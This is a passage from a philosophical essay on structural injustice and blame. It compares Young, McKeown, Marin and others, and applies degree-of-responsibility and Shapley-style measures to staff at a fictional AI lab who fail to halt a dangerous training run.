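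Young contrasts her model with what she calls the liability model, under which we look for an agent whose voluntary and informed action caused the harm. She would keep the liability model. She says managers who break labour law deserve punishment and governments deserve blame for failing to enforce it, but she claims that this kind of judgement does not address the rest of the problem.

One of her reasons is that nobody can trace a particular part of a worker's hardship to a particular action by a shopper or company. Another is that blame singles people out. When a court convicts a factory manager, it is easy to conclude that nobody else is responsible, and the next factory goes on as before. Blame also looks for departures from normal conditions, although in these cases the normal conditions themselves need to change. Finally, Young thinks that blame is politically counterproductive because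 people who are accused become defensive and look for somebody else to accuse. She says that executives and shoe buyers "rightly become indignant" when activists seem to blame them for conditions in the factories.

These reasons are not equally strong when applied to powerful people. The causal reason is convincing for a shopper who buys one shirt but much weaker for a director who decides what a company pays thousands of suppliers, because her decision is easy to identify and has large effects. The political reason, if correct, shows only that accusing the director may be unwise, not that she is blameless.

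Young's critics have also asked whether a duty can stay free of blame when a person ignores it. Bulgan and Gentile (2024), in *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory*, report that Martha Nussbaum, and later Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, argued that people have little reason to take up a responsibility for the future if they know nobody will blame them for failing to meet it. Goodin and Barry add that Young's reasons for setting aside responsibility for the past apply equally to responsibility for the future. If nobody can tell what a shopper contributed, it is hard to see how her contribution can give her a duty either. Young could reply that it is enough to know the shopper took part. Young would then need to explain why taking part can create a duty but never any degree of blame.

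### McKeown on the powerful

Maeve McKeown thinks that Young went wrong by treating everyone as more or less trapped. In her chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?*, a collection edited by Browne and McKeown (2024), she argues that social positions exist before the people who fill them and give some of those people power over others. A landlord need not threaten a tenant, because both know that he can evict her and that the courts and police will support him. Structures penalize people for acting against their own interest but do not prevent them from doing so, and powerful agents have more freedom than others to decide how to act.

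McKeown therefore doubts that Sandy's predicament is nobody's fault. She cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who found that in American housing courts 90% of landlords have a lawyer and 90% of tenants do not. A scheme in the South Bronx that gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Desmond also proposes housing vouchers for all low-income families. McKeown argues that if such remedies exist and governments do not adopt them, the injustice is avoidable.

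She divides structural injustice into three types.

| Type | Do powerful agents intend the outcome? | Is it foreseeable? | Can anyone remedy it? | Her example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No | No, short of changing the whole system | Climate change, perhaps |
| Avoidable | No | Yes | Yes, but those who can fail to | Housing deprivation |
| Deliberate | Yes, because they benefit | Yes | Yes, but those who can keep it going | Sweatshop labour |

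McKeown's example of deliberate injustice is multinational clothing companies, which keep labour cheap by lobbying governments, writing their own industry standards and adopting lax codes of conduct. She holds that those who deliberately perpetuate an injustice are morally responsible for it, as are those who could relieve it but do not. McKeown thinks power exposes people to blame, whereas Young thought it increased a responsibility that carries no blame.

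The three types do not cover every case. Climate change is a poor example of a pure injustice, because scientists have foreseen its effects for decades. McKeown mentions it because ending it might require a different economic system, and she accepts that states and companies that could do more may still be blameworthy. An injustice that everyone can foresee but no single agent can stop falls between her pure and avoidable types. This gap is awkward because an agent in that position may still be able to reduce the harm or make it less likely.

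Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, admires McKeown's work but objects that she relies on intention without analysing it. He cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who distinguishes what people intend from what they do intentionally. A company might pay its suppliers less to raise its profits, knowing that wages will fall but not wanting them to. On Bratman's view, it lowers wages intentionally without intending to, and it is unclear whether McKeown should call the result deliberate or merely avoidable. She holds the powerful morally responsible in both cases, so the answer mainly affects how much blame they deserve.

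Bufacchi also worries that deliberate structural injustice is just personal injustice on a larger scale. The idea of structural injustice was attractive because it explained wrongs for which no individual was responsible, and bringing intention back in may lose this advantage. Bulgan and Gentile report similar doubts from two other commentators, Mara Marin and Rossella De Bernardi. Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, avoids the problem by defining structural injustice as injustice that nobody can trace to a culprit. She suggests that a case can stop being structural and become one that involves fault. Despite their different definitions, Browne and McKeown can both say that the head of a clothing company is to blame if her decisions keep wages down and she knows it.

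A more serious difficulty is deciding who the powerful are. Bufacchi complains that McKeown moves too quickly from power to domination. He draws on the political scientist Keith Dowding, who warns that when one group cannot get what it wants, we should not infer that another group is strong enough to stop it. The first group may simply have failed to organise, and those who benefit may be lucky rather than powerful. Dowding's example is a court where conservative judges outnumber liberals by six to three. The conservatives get their way on every ideological question, though each of them has one vote, the same as each liberal.

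A landlord who owns one house has power over his tenant, but McKeown herself says that one person's action in the housing market does not change its structure. He profits from high rents but cannot lower them across the city. The South Bronx scheme is evidence of the power of those who can pay for lawyers, usually governments. McKeown's claim about blame is therefore most plausible when we can say what a particular agent could have done and what that would have changed.

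### Marin on power from within

Marin (2024), in *Structural Responsibility*, rejects the assumption that power belongs mainly to those at the top. She thinks structures survive only because people keep acting out their parts, so people can change a structure by acting differently in the positions they already have. Her main illustration is the 1970s campaign for wages for housework. Its organisers argued that capitalism depended on women's unpaid labour, and they called on housewives to treat it as work and demand payment. Only the people who did the housework could disrupt the arrangement in this way.

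Whether such an action succeeds also depends on how others interpret it. Marin's chapter in the collection on structural injustice gives the example of Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus. Most white Southerners saw her as breaking the rules, but her refusal became effective resistance because another public saw it as a claim to equality. Similarly, Young attributed the success of students who campaigned against sweatshops to their ability to persuade and organise, but Marin thinks it also mattered that people saw college students as respectable and knowledgeable.

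Marin's account helps explain why people without authority can still have duties. The engineers in the fictional laboratory have no authority to halt a run, but no run could continue if enough of them stopped working. The chief executive can use her power immediately, while each engineer's power depends on what the other 44 do. Marin says that a person has a reason to act because her actions can transform the structure "when others similarly situated act in the same way", but others often do not. Her theory better explains why ordinary participants share a responsibility than what one of them should do when the rest keep working.

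### The strong stranger

If power is enough to create a duty, a powerful outsider seems to owe as much as someone who is deeply involved. Suppose the laboratory has promised to halt any run that an outsider can show to be dangerous. A retired physicist with no connection to the company works out that the current run is very dangerous, and he can prove it in one phone call. The chief executive has reached the same conclusion and can also halt the run with one call. Most people would probably say that both should call, but that the chief executive owes it to the people in danger more than the physicist does.

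Singer has no reason to agree that the chief executive owes more than the physicist. Both can prevent something terrible with little sacrifice, so both ought to do it, and his principle doesn't depend on how close they are to the problem. Goodin's original principle gives the same result, because the potential victims are equally vulnerable to each of them. Wenar's rule may even give the wrong result. If the chief executive would have to face an angry board and the physicist would lose only five minutes, the physicist can avert the threat with less sacrifice, so the duty falls on him first.

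The Kew Gardens principles handle this case a little better. While the chief executive can still be expected to act, the physicist is not the last resort and may reasonably wait, if there is time. Once he learns that she has refused, he knows of the need, can easily meet it and has nobody else to rely on. The principles explain why she should act first, but they do not explain why her duty should be weightier than his, because they were written for people who did not contribute to the harm.

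Young can explain the difference by pointing out that the chief executive takes part in the process that creates the danger, while the physicist does not. Only the chief executive has a responsibility based on social connection, which her power then increases. Marin reaches a similar result with a different argument. She objects to basing responsibility for unjust structures on a general duty of justice because such a duty would bind French residents to reform American racism for the same reasons as Americans. She thinks the reason to act should come from a person's own position in the structure. McKeown's position is less clear. She discusses agents who have positions within a structure, but if the capacity to remedy an injustice and the failure to use it are enough for moral responsibility, a physicist who puts down the phone meets the same conditions as the chief executive.

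A weakness of Young's and Marin's answer is that neither model gives the physicist any reason to make the call. But Young offers her model as a supplement to other kinds of responsibility, so she could accept a duty of rescue alongside it. Combining the two seems the best solution. Power alone gives both people a duty to prevent the disaster when they can do so easily. The chief executive has a further duty because the danger comes from a project she directs, and Collins's idea that separate connections can add up explains why her burden is heavier. If neither of them calls, both have failed to rescue people they could easily have saved, but only the chief executive has also allowed her company to go on endangering them.

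## When does failing to use power deserve blame?

The physicist who puts down the phone and the chief executive who lets her dangerous run continue have both failed to use a power they had. Blaming either of them takes more than that. The reasoning concerns a particular person and a particular step she might have taken against a harm, such as halting a run or reporting a fault:

1. She had a duty to take the step.
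2. She was able to take it.
3. She knew that she had reason to take it, or her ignorance was her own fault.
4. She had no other adequate excuse.
5. She did not take it.
6. Therefore, she is to blame for not taking it.

The fourth premise includes the word "other" because inability and innocent ignorance are excuses too. The conclusion concerns blame for the omission, not for the harm. If the chief executive ignores a serious warning and the run happens to end safely, she may still be to blame for not halting it, but there is no harm to blame her for. If harm does follow, blaming her for it also requires the premise that halting the run would have made the harm less likely. Her power to halt the run is therefore relevant to the second premise, and her power to prevent harm is relevant to this additional one.

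### Power without a duty

Rosa and Paul live on either side of a man who has gone on holiday. Both can see that his tomatoes are dying, and each has a hose that would reach them. Rosa promised to water the plants, but Paul did not. If neither waters them, Rosa is to blame for the dead tomatoes. Paul may be a poor neighbour, but he has done nothing wrong. They have the same power and knowledge, so the difference in blame has to come from Rosa's promise.

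*Agency without Action* (Bonicalzi and De Caro, 2022) argues that a person is responsible for knowingly failing to intervene only if she both could and should have intervened. Its example is the murder of Kitty Genovese, the case behind the Kew Gardens principles. Neighbours who heard the attack could have called the police, and Mary Ann, the girlfriend Genovese lived with, could have walked her home through a rough area. Bonicalzi and De Caro would blame the neighbours but not Mary Ann, because people have a duty to help someone in immediate distress but no duty to escort their partners home. The comparison isolates the effect of duty less well than the tomato example, since Mary Ann, unlike the neighbours, did not know about the attack, and she would have been in danger herself.

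Bonicalzi and De Caro think that the duty to intervene can come from a promise or a role. They hold that roles normally bind only people who have agreed to take them on, as a chief executive has, so they do not treat "witness" as a role. They add that some duties, such as the duty to rescue, need no agreement. If Paul watches a toddler drown in the neighbour's pond, he is to blame even though he has promised nothing. His power to help gives him a duty here because the danger is grave and helping is easy, much as Singer argued.

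Anyone who thinks Paul deserves a little blame even for the tomatoes presumably also thinks that neighbours owe each other five minutes of watering, so the disagreement is about Paul's duties.

### Nussbaum's objection

Young held that nearly everyone who takes part in an unjust social process has a duty to help change it, but that this duty carries no blame. In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people who neglect this duty eventually deserve blame. Suppose that in January a shopper has a responsibility to join with others against sweatshops, and she does nothing all year. By December, she has failed to do something she ought to have done, which is what people ordinarily blame each other for. If Young replies that the shopper has a new responsibility for the coming year, the shopper could neglect that one too, and every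 later one, without ever deserving blame.

Young died in August 2006 and left *Responsibility for Justice* unfinished, as Risse (2011) explains in his review of the same title. Others therefore have to construct any answer to Nussbaum on Young's behalf.

She could say that the duty has no deadline. A shopper who ignored sweatshops this year may have spent her evenings campaigning for tenants. This is a good defence of that shopper, but not of someone who has never acted against any injustice. It also does not apply to a duty with a deadline, such as the duty to halt a dangerous run before it finishes.

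Young also accepted that people can fairly criticise one another for doing too little. Criticising people for wrongly doing too little, when they have no adequate excuse, is already blaming them, so criticism would not give Young an alternative to blame. She can still reject the resentment and punishment that often accompany blame.

The best answer is probably to concede part of the objection. The shopper is to blame for doing nothing, but it does not follow that she is to blame for the workers' low wages, which is the judgement Young most wanted to avoid. The concession is still a problem for Young, because she also thought that accusations make people defensive. The review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* gives some reason to think the problem is small. It argues that campaigners against sweatshops succeeded partly because they blamed large companies such as Nike,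 whose shoes their audience was wearing, and that this encouraged ordinary consumers to act instead of making them feel excused.

Young traced her separation of guilt from responsibility to Hannah Arendt, who wrote about German responsibility for Nazi crimes. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, argues that Young misread Arendt. Arendt wrote that political responsibility presupposes a minimum of political power and that "complete powerlessness" is a valid excuse for staying out of public life. Beck infers that people who have some power but refuse this responsibility can be blameworthy. On this reading, gaining power exposes a person to blame by removing an excuse, and ability works the same way in the second premise.

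### Responsibility as a requirement to care

The specific acts that a duty to prevent harm requires usually depend on the circumstances. Parents are responsible for their child's health, but what this requires of them depends on whether the child is ill, what treatment exists and what else they have to do. Björnsson and Brülde, in *Normative responsibilities*, therefore propose that being responsible for something means being morally required to care, to some degree and within some limits, about how well it goes. By caring, they mean a disposition to notice relevant information and act on it, which doesn't require affection. In their example, Mr Spock from *Star Trek* may care more about a child in this sense than someone with much warmer feelings.

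They derive requirements to act from the requirement to care:

- Under the right circumstances, caring about something ensures that a person does certain things. A parent who cares about a hungry child feeds it.
- If caring as much as she should would have ensured the act, then her failure to act shows that she did not care enough.
- A person is to blame for a failure when it is the normal result of not caring enough.
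- So the acts she has to perform are those that the right amount of care would ensure.

This reduces much of the numbered argument to whether she would have acted if she had cared as much as she should. She would not have if she was unable to act or if nothing could have alerted her to the danger. She also would not have if a more important duty kept her away, because proper care would have kept her away too. A chief executive who never reads safety reports fails the test even if she did not know about the fault, because paying attention is part of caring.

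On this account, the step from duty to blame looks easy, partly because Björnsson and Brülde define a moral requirement as something that makes a person liable to blame if she fails to meet it. So a person who innocently fails to prevent a harm has broken no requirement. Others would say that she failed in her duty but has an excuse. The difference affects what she owes afterwards, because only someone who thinks she failed in a duty can ask her to make up for it on that ground.

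They discuss six sources of responsibility, including capacity, which they follow Miller in dividing into how effectively someone can help and how burdensome helping would be. They suggest that the duty of the person who can help with the least burden may grow when technology reduces that burden, as mobile phones did. Some of the other sources resemble Miller's connections, but promises and agreements are an addition that is useful for thinking about employees.

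They also distinguish primary responsibilities from secondary ones, which arise when somebody else fails. In their example, Alex and Billy adopt a child on the understanding that Billy will do most of the parenting and Alex will step in if necessary. If Billy abandons the child, Alex may have full responsibility for the child. The research leads in the fictional laboratory are in a similar position if their job is to watch for danger and the chief executive's job is to act on what they find. Once she ignores them, they have to consider what they can do themselves, since two of them would be enough to halt the run.

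### What counts as being able

The second premise reflects the principle that "ought implies can". The principle is hard to dispute in general, but "can" has more than one sense. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, uses several beach scenes to find the sense that matters. In each, John believes a child will drown unless he saves him, and decides not to bother.

In the first scene, from Fischer and Ravizza, sharks that John does not know about would have eaten him before he reached the child. Clarke agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, although he may be responsible for not trying. In a second scene, adapted from Harry Frankfurt, there are no sharks, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would have stopped him from deciding to help if he had seriously considered it. John never considers it, so the monitor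 does nothing. Clarke thinks John is responsible for failing to save the child in this scene, even though in one sense he could not have done so.

If John had intended to save the child, he would have been able to do so in the second scene but not in the first. Clarke proposes that a person is responsible for an omission only if she would have been able to do the thing had she intended to. He does not think this condition is sufficient. For omissions that result from a decision, he suggests that she must also be responsible for the decision and have had the power to form the opposite intention. Stricter ability theorists reply that in the second scene John is to blame for deciding not to help, which is an action, and not for failing to save the child.

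Clarke adds an exception for people who disable themselves. Suppose a man released sharks yesterday so that nobody could save a drowning child, and today he watches a child drown. He cannot save the child, but he may be responsible for not saving the child because he is responsible for being unable to. The exception matters in companies, where people can give away their authority. If a chief executive signs a contract that lets a partner firm decide whether runs continue, so that she never has to make an unpopular decision, she cannot escape blame for the next dangerous run by pointing to the contract.

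It is less clear whether ability affects how much blame a person deserves or only what they are blamed for. Suppose the chief executive ignores a warning, but the chair of the board had secretly told the engineers to disregard any order to stop the run. On Clarke's view, the chief executive is responsible only for failing to try to stop the run, not for failing to stop it. Bonicalzi and De Caro consider a witness who does not phone the police and does not know that her phone is broken. Her only failure is not trying to call, but they think she can be as blameworthy as a witness with a working phone. By the same reasoning, the chair's secret instruction would not reduce the blame the chief executive deserves.

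### Not knowing

The chief executive of a large organisation often has a better excuse than this, which is that nobody told her. *Due Regard* (Björnsson 2022), a handout for a talk in Vienna, distinguishes six degrees of ignorance in a person who fails to help somebody. The table applies these degrees to a chief executive who lets a dangerous run continue, and compares Björnsson's view with two stricter ones.

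| The chief executive's knowledge | Is she to blame, if blame requires knowing the act is wrong? | If it requires knowing the facts that make it wrong? | On Björnsson's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows that continuing is wrong and hardly cares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She knows the danger but thinks her own profit justifies it | No | Yes | Yes |
| She knows the danger but cares too little to ask whether continuing is wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
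| She has all the evidence but has not drawn the conclusion, because she cares too little | No | No | Yes |
| She has had hints that would have made a caring person investigate | No | No | Yes |
| She has had no hints | No | No | No |

The first of the stricter views is hard to accept when applied to people in power, because it excuses any who sincerely believe that the rules do not apply to them. The second gives them a reason to avoid information, for example by not opening their post. Björnsson draws the line between the first five cases and the last because only in the first five does the failure come from caring too little.

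Forgetting is harder to judge. Suppose the chief executive means to read an engineer's warning after lunch but forgets, and that she would have acted on it if she had read it. The philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless trace blame in such cases to an earlier moment, when the person could still have guarded against forgetting. On their approach, she may be to blame for not making a note. Clarke thinks it is not obvious that blame must always trace back in this way. If she still had the power to intend to read the warning, and would have read it had she intended to, perhaps she is directly responsible for not reading it. If the warning had been deleted by mistake, she would be responsible only for not trying to read it, just as a man who forgets to buy milk is not responsible for coming home without it if the shop had none.

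Forgetting is also a problem for views that base blame on a lack of care, because parents who love their children have forgotten them in hot cars. Björnsson suggests that people who take part in a practice must be reliable enough to do certain things in certain circumstances, and that a generally caring person can fall short of this on one occasion. He leaves open how far short she falls. For the head of a laboratory, this reliability probably includes making sure that acting on urgent warnings does not depend on her memory.

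### Strong and weak abilities

On the views so far, a person either has an ability or lacks it. One ability theorist, however, proposes that responsibility for an omission comes in degrees, depending on how strong the relevant ability was. The theorist devised this proposal for harms that many people together fail to prevent, such as climate change, where some could have done far more than others. It also supports the claim that careless neglect is worse in a person who could have prevented more.

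Suppose that everyone on the laboratory's staff learns of a fault and stays silent. The chief executive could certainly have stopped the run by ordering a halt. A research lead would have needed to persuade one of the other two leads. If each of them would have agreed with probability 0.5, independently of the other, her chance of success would have been 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An engineer who wrote to the board might have had one chance in twenty of stopping the run. On the proposal, the chief executive is the most responsible for the run's continuing, the research lead less so, and the engineer the least.

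These probabilities are only a rough guide to the strength of an ability. The best basketball players make about 40% of their three-point shots, and a person tossing a coin gets heads about half the time, but only the players have much control over the result. A research lead who would succeed because her colleagues respect her judgement has a stronger ability than one who would succeed because they happen to be in a good mood.

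One difficulty is that strength seems to matter less when we consider the decision to stay silent. If the engineer and the chief executive both kept quiet because they did not care who was hurt, they showed much the same indifference. A defender of the proposal can answer that ignoring a danger one could certainly end takes more indifference than ignoring one that a letter would probably not affect. This is plausible, and it fits Björnsson's suggestion that the degree of blame depends on the value of the outcome and on how far the person fell short of what others can properly demand. But this reply works only if people know how strong their abilities are. The executive whose order the engineers would secretly have disregarded had a weak ability but thought it was strong, and she was as indifferent as she would have been if she were right.

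Omissions are also harder to judge in practice than actions. Acting shows that a person was able to act, but when she fails to act, observers have to guess what would have happened if she had tried, and they can easily be wrong. A research lead may look as powerful as her colleague on an organisation chart even though nobody has listened to her for years. People who blame a whole management team for not stopping something will probably blame some members who could not have stopped it.

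### Does high office make the right act easier?

Another view is that people deserve less blame the harder it is to do the right thing. Nelkin argued in 2016 that difficulty affects how much praise or blame people deserve, and that an act can be difficult because it takes effort or because it demands a sacrifice. D. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson built on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control to argue similarly in 2013 that people are more responsible the better their minds respond to reasons. If two executives ignore the same warning, but one has slept four hours a night for a month, she may have been less able to take it in, and would then deserve less blame on this view.

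The stronger a person's ability to do something, the less effort it usually takes her, so difficulty and strength of ability are closely related. Sacrifice is what she gives up by acting, such as the ruined clothes in Ballivian's beach case, and it does not reduce her ability to act. Sacrifice therefore belongs with the fourth premise, or perhaps the first.

Not every difficulty should reduce blame. A greedy executive may find it agonising to give up a bonus that a kinder one would give up easily, and it would be odd to blame her less because she is greedier. The account of responsibility as care suggests that difficulty should reduce blame to the extent that a person who cared as much as she should would also have found the act difficult. On this account, difficulty caused by exhaustion reduces blame, at least if the executive could not help being tired, but difficulty caused by greed does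 not.

High office usually makes the right act take much less effort. A chief executive can stop a dangerous run by giving an order, while an engineer has to collect evidence, find somebody who will listen, and perhaps try again if that fails.

A larger financial loss is not always a larger sacrifice. Suppose that the chief executive would lose $20 million in bonuses by halting the run, while an engineer who forced a halt would lose his $150,000 job. If she has $40 million left and he has two months' rent, his loss will change his life far more than her loss will change hers. She may also lose a reputation she spent decades building, and other people may lose their jobs because of her decision. These burdens are real, but they excuse her less than they would excuse somebody who had them forced on him, because she accepted a post in which such decisions were foreseeable and receives a large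 salary partly for making them.

High office can make it harder to see that something is wrong. Subordinates soften bad news, and a person whose staff always agree with her may come to think that she is usually right. By the standard of Coates and Swenson, this could reduce her blame, since she cannot respond to reasons she never hears. But she has more influence than anyone else over what she hears. If she promotes people who bring good news and sidelines those who bring warnings, her ignorance is largely her own doing, and it should excuse her about as much as the contract that gave away her authority to halt.

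## Can a person's blame exceed their causal share of the harm?

Suppose a training run at the fictional laboratory goes ahead because nobody halts it. All the staff know it is dangerous, none has an excuse, and the finished model causes serious harm. The chief executive did 10% of the work and each research lead did 15%. If blame were proportional to work, she would deserve less of it than any of the leads, although she could have stopped the run with one order. Most people would find that hard to accept.

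One could resist the conclusion by arguing that she caused more than 10% of the harm, because a person can help cause something in ways other than working on it. One could also accept that she caused only 10% and argue that blame depends on more than causal share. Choosing between these replies requires a way to measure causal shares, and the available measures give different results.

Blame does not come in percentages, so the question makes most sense as a comparison between two people. If the chief executive deserves twice as much blame as a lead but has a smaller causal share, something other than causal share must be adding to her blame or reducing the lead's.

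### Three measures of a causal share

The simplest measure of a person's causal share is their share of the inputs to the work. If someone put in *w* and the total is *W*, their share is *w*/*W*. At the laboratory, the engineers together have 45%, the leads together have 45%, and the chief executive has 10%. A real company would first have to choose a unit, and the chief executive's share would probably be tiny in lines of code and large in money raised. Whatever the unit, an owner who did no work but could have ended the run with a phone call has a share of zero.

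The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an outcome came to depending on a particular person. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a change in her conduct would change the outcome. Then

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

A person whose conduct did not cause the harm has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before any single vote became decisive.

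For the run that nobody halted, the steps are:

- Chief executive: had she given the order, the run would have stopped with everyone else acting just as they did. So *k* = 0, and her degree is 1/(0 + 1) = 1.
- Each research lead: her refusal would have stopped the run only if one other lead had also refused. So *k* = 1, and her degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- Each engineer: whatever the others did, the rules gave his refusal no effect on whether the run continued. His degree is 0.

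These figures add up to 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5, so they are not shares of a single total. They also depend on which possibilities one considers. The engineers score 0 because the calculation includes only the official ways of halting a run. If a walkout by any 30 engineers would also halt it, and the calculation included that possibility, each engineer's degree would be 1/30, because 29 others would have to walk out before one engineer's refusal became decisive.

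The measure can also ignore how much each person did. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear only 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They propose weighting each person by the amount dumped, but this does not change the result in their example. The porch would have stood if either person had dumped nothing, so *k* is 0 for both and each has a degree of 1, with or without weights. (Their paper gives 1/2, apparently by mistake.) Weights would matter if either load alone could bring the porch down, and the two people would then score 0.9 and 0.1.

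Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their "degree of responsibility", and they concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person would expect to have given what they believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullets has a degree of blame of 1 for a death he did nothing to cause. So in this technical sense, blame can exceed causal responsibility when a person expected to make more difference than they did.

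A voter who decides an election 1–0 and one on the winning side of a 100–99 vote both have a degree of responsibility of 1, yet the second may feel that his responsibility is more diffuse. Chockler and Halpern mention work on a definition that would separate the two using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the people who jointly produce it. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had adapted it in 1954 to measure power in committees, and their index is the third measure. To compute it for the laboratory, we suppose that people refuse to continue one at a time, in a random order. The pivotal person is the one whose refusal stops the run.

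halting-power index = (number of orders in which the person is pivotal) / (number of possible orders)

An engineer is never pivotal, so his index is 0, and leaving the engineers out does not change the other figures. The remaining four people can refuse in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders.

- Chief executive: she is pivotal if she comes first (6 orders) or second, after one lead (6 orders). If she comes later, two leads have already stopped the run. Her index is 12/24 = 1/2.
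- Each research lead: she is pivotal only if she comes second and another lead came first. Either of the other two leads could come first, and the last two people can follow in 2 orders, which makes 2 × 2 = 4. Her index is 4/24 = 1/6.

The indices add up to 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 = 1. They depend only on the rules for halting a run. If one lead refuses and the other two do not, her index is still 1/6, although she did everything the rules allowed. The index therefore measures the power to halt a run rather than how people used that power, so it may not be a causal share at all.

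| Position | Share of inputs | Degree of responsibility | Halting-power index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 10% | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each research lead | 15% | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Each engineer | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Total for all 49 people | 100% | 2.5 | 1 |

The chief executive scores two-thirds as high as a lead on inputs, twice as high on degree of responsibility, and three times as high on halting power. If she deserves exactly twice as much blame as a lead, her blame is proportional to her degree of responsibility, but more than her inputs would suggest and less than her halting power would suggest. All three measures concern the run, whereas the final harm may also depend on what rival companies do.

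### Parfit on dividing a total

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dividing an outcome among the people who produce it leads to bad decisions. On what he called the share-of-the-total view, each person produces only his own share. In one of his cases, four people can together save a hundred lives, nobody else can take their places, and one of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. His share of the joint rescue would be 25 lives, so on this view he should leave and save the fifty. But then the hundred die, and fifty fewer people survive. In another case, a fifth rescuer is ready to replace him, and he could save ten people elsewhere. His share is still 25, which seems to favour joining, but the hundred will be saved without him, so he should save the ten.

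A chief executive could make the same mistake. Suppose that a run will kill a hundred people if it continues, and that halting it will delay a medicine that would have saved thirty others. If she counts only her 10% share of the deaths from the run, she will weigh ten lives against thirty and let it continue, even though halting it would have led to seventy fewer deaths.

Parfit was discussing what people ought to do, so someone could accept his argument and still divide blame by causal share. But if a person's decision was wrong because it led to a hundred deaths, it is strange to judge it afterwards as though it had led to ten.

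Parfit also considered two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither makes a difference alone, but Parfit thinks that each acts wrongly because together they harm the victim. To keep irrelevant people out of the group, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. At the laboratory, that group is the chief executive alone. This excludes the leads, none of whom could have stopped the run alone, and it seems wrong that they should escape blame because somebody else could have stopped it more easily. Counting every group that has no unnecessary members would include them, since any two leads form such a group.

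### Should responsibility follow causal contribution?

Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, finds it plausible that a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to her causal contribution to it. She calls this principle Proportionality and shows that it is hard to apply. Two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same victim, who dies. In one version, either bullet would have killed him. In the other, he is unusually hardy, and it takes both bullets to kill him. The assassins' intentions and actions are the same in both versions, so the only question is whether their causal contributions are too.

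Whether a person's blame can exceed their causal share of the harm depends on what causation is. Suppose two assassins each shoot a victim once. One bullet is enough to kill an ordinary victim, but a hardy victim dies only if hit by both. If a cause produces its effect, for instance by transferring energy to it, each assassin did all of the killing when the victim was ordinary and only part of it when the victim was hardy. If an effect instead depends on its cause, each assassin seems to contribute more when the victim is hardy, because the hardy victim would have lived if either assassin had not fired, while the ordinary victim would have died anyway. Bernstein finds both views reasonable and sees no principled rule for choosing between them.

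The production and dependence ideas of causal contribution give opposite rankings of the laboratory's staff. On the production idea, each lead contributed more than the chief executive, because each put more into the run. On the dependence idea, the chief executive contributed more, because the run depended on her failure to halt it and not on any single lead's failure to do so.

Production seems the worse guide to blame. In another of Bernstein's examples, a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician gains access to the controls and presses the launch button. The scientist transferred much more energy to the weapon, but the politician seems more responsible for the launch. Bernstein acknowledges that this is partly because the politician's intentions were worse, but she thinks one could construct similar cases without bad intentions.

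Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, in *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, defend Proportionality. They would measure how close a contribution comes to being sufficient for the outcome, rather than necessary for it. This works for the assassins, but applying it to failures to act may remove the difference between the chief executive and the leads. The run goes ahead if she and any two leads all fail to act. Her failure is sufficient only in combination with two others, and so is each lead's, so on a simple count they have equal causal shares. A measure that included how likely each person was to refuse might distinguish them again.

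Proportionality also makes responsibility depend on luck. Bernstein describes "proportionality luck", in which circumstances outside a person's control change her share of the responsibility for an outcome that occurs anyway. Suppose one research lead refuses to continue and the other two carry on without knowing. Either of them could now stop the run by refusing, so each one's degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1, although neither has done anything different. Someone who thinks blame should depend only on what people control cannot accept both Proportionality and this measure.

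Other people's decisions also affect who has the opportunity to do wrong. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, imagines a teacher who seats two very similar seven-year-olds. One of them sits beside a boy who becomes his best friend and persuades him, when they are twenty, to commit a serious assault. If the teacher had swapped the two, the other would have committed the assault. Tadros thinks the one who commits it is responsible for it, though he had no say in the seating. He also argues that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, even if nobody finds out. Decisions that lead one person rather than another to do wrong can therefore, he argues, be fair or unfair.

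Tadros's argument helps answer a complaint the chief executive might make, though he does not propose dividing blame by causal share. The laboratory's rules let only her halt a run with a single order, so only she could fail in that way. If Tadros is right, this does not excuse her when she fails, but it does give the people who write the rules a reason to make it easier for her to act well, for her sake as well as for the people in danger.

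### Paying for a harm and being blamed for it

According to Kaiserman's *Cause and Context* (2016), the legal scholar Richard Wright denies that one thing can be more of a cause than another, while Bernstein and others accept it. Kaiserman himself holds that causation is all or nothing, but that several events can cause an effect together and contribute to different extents. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the stronger claim that causation itself is a matter of degree.

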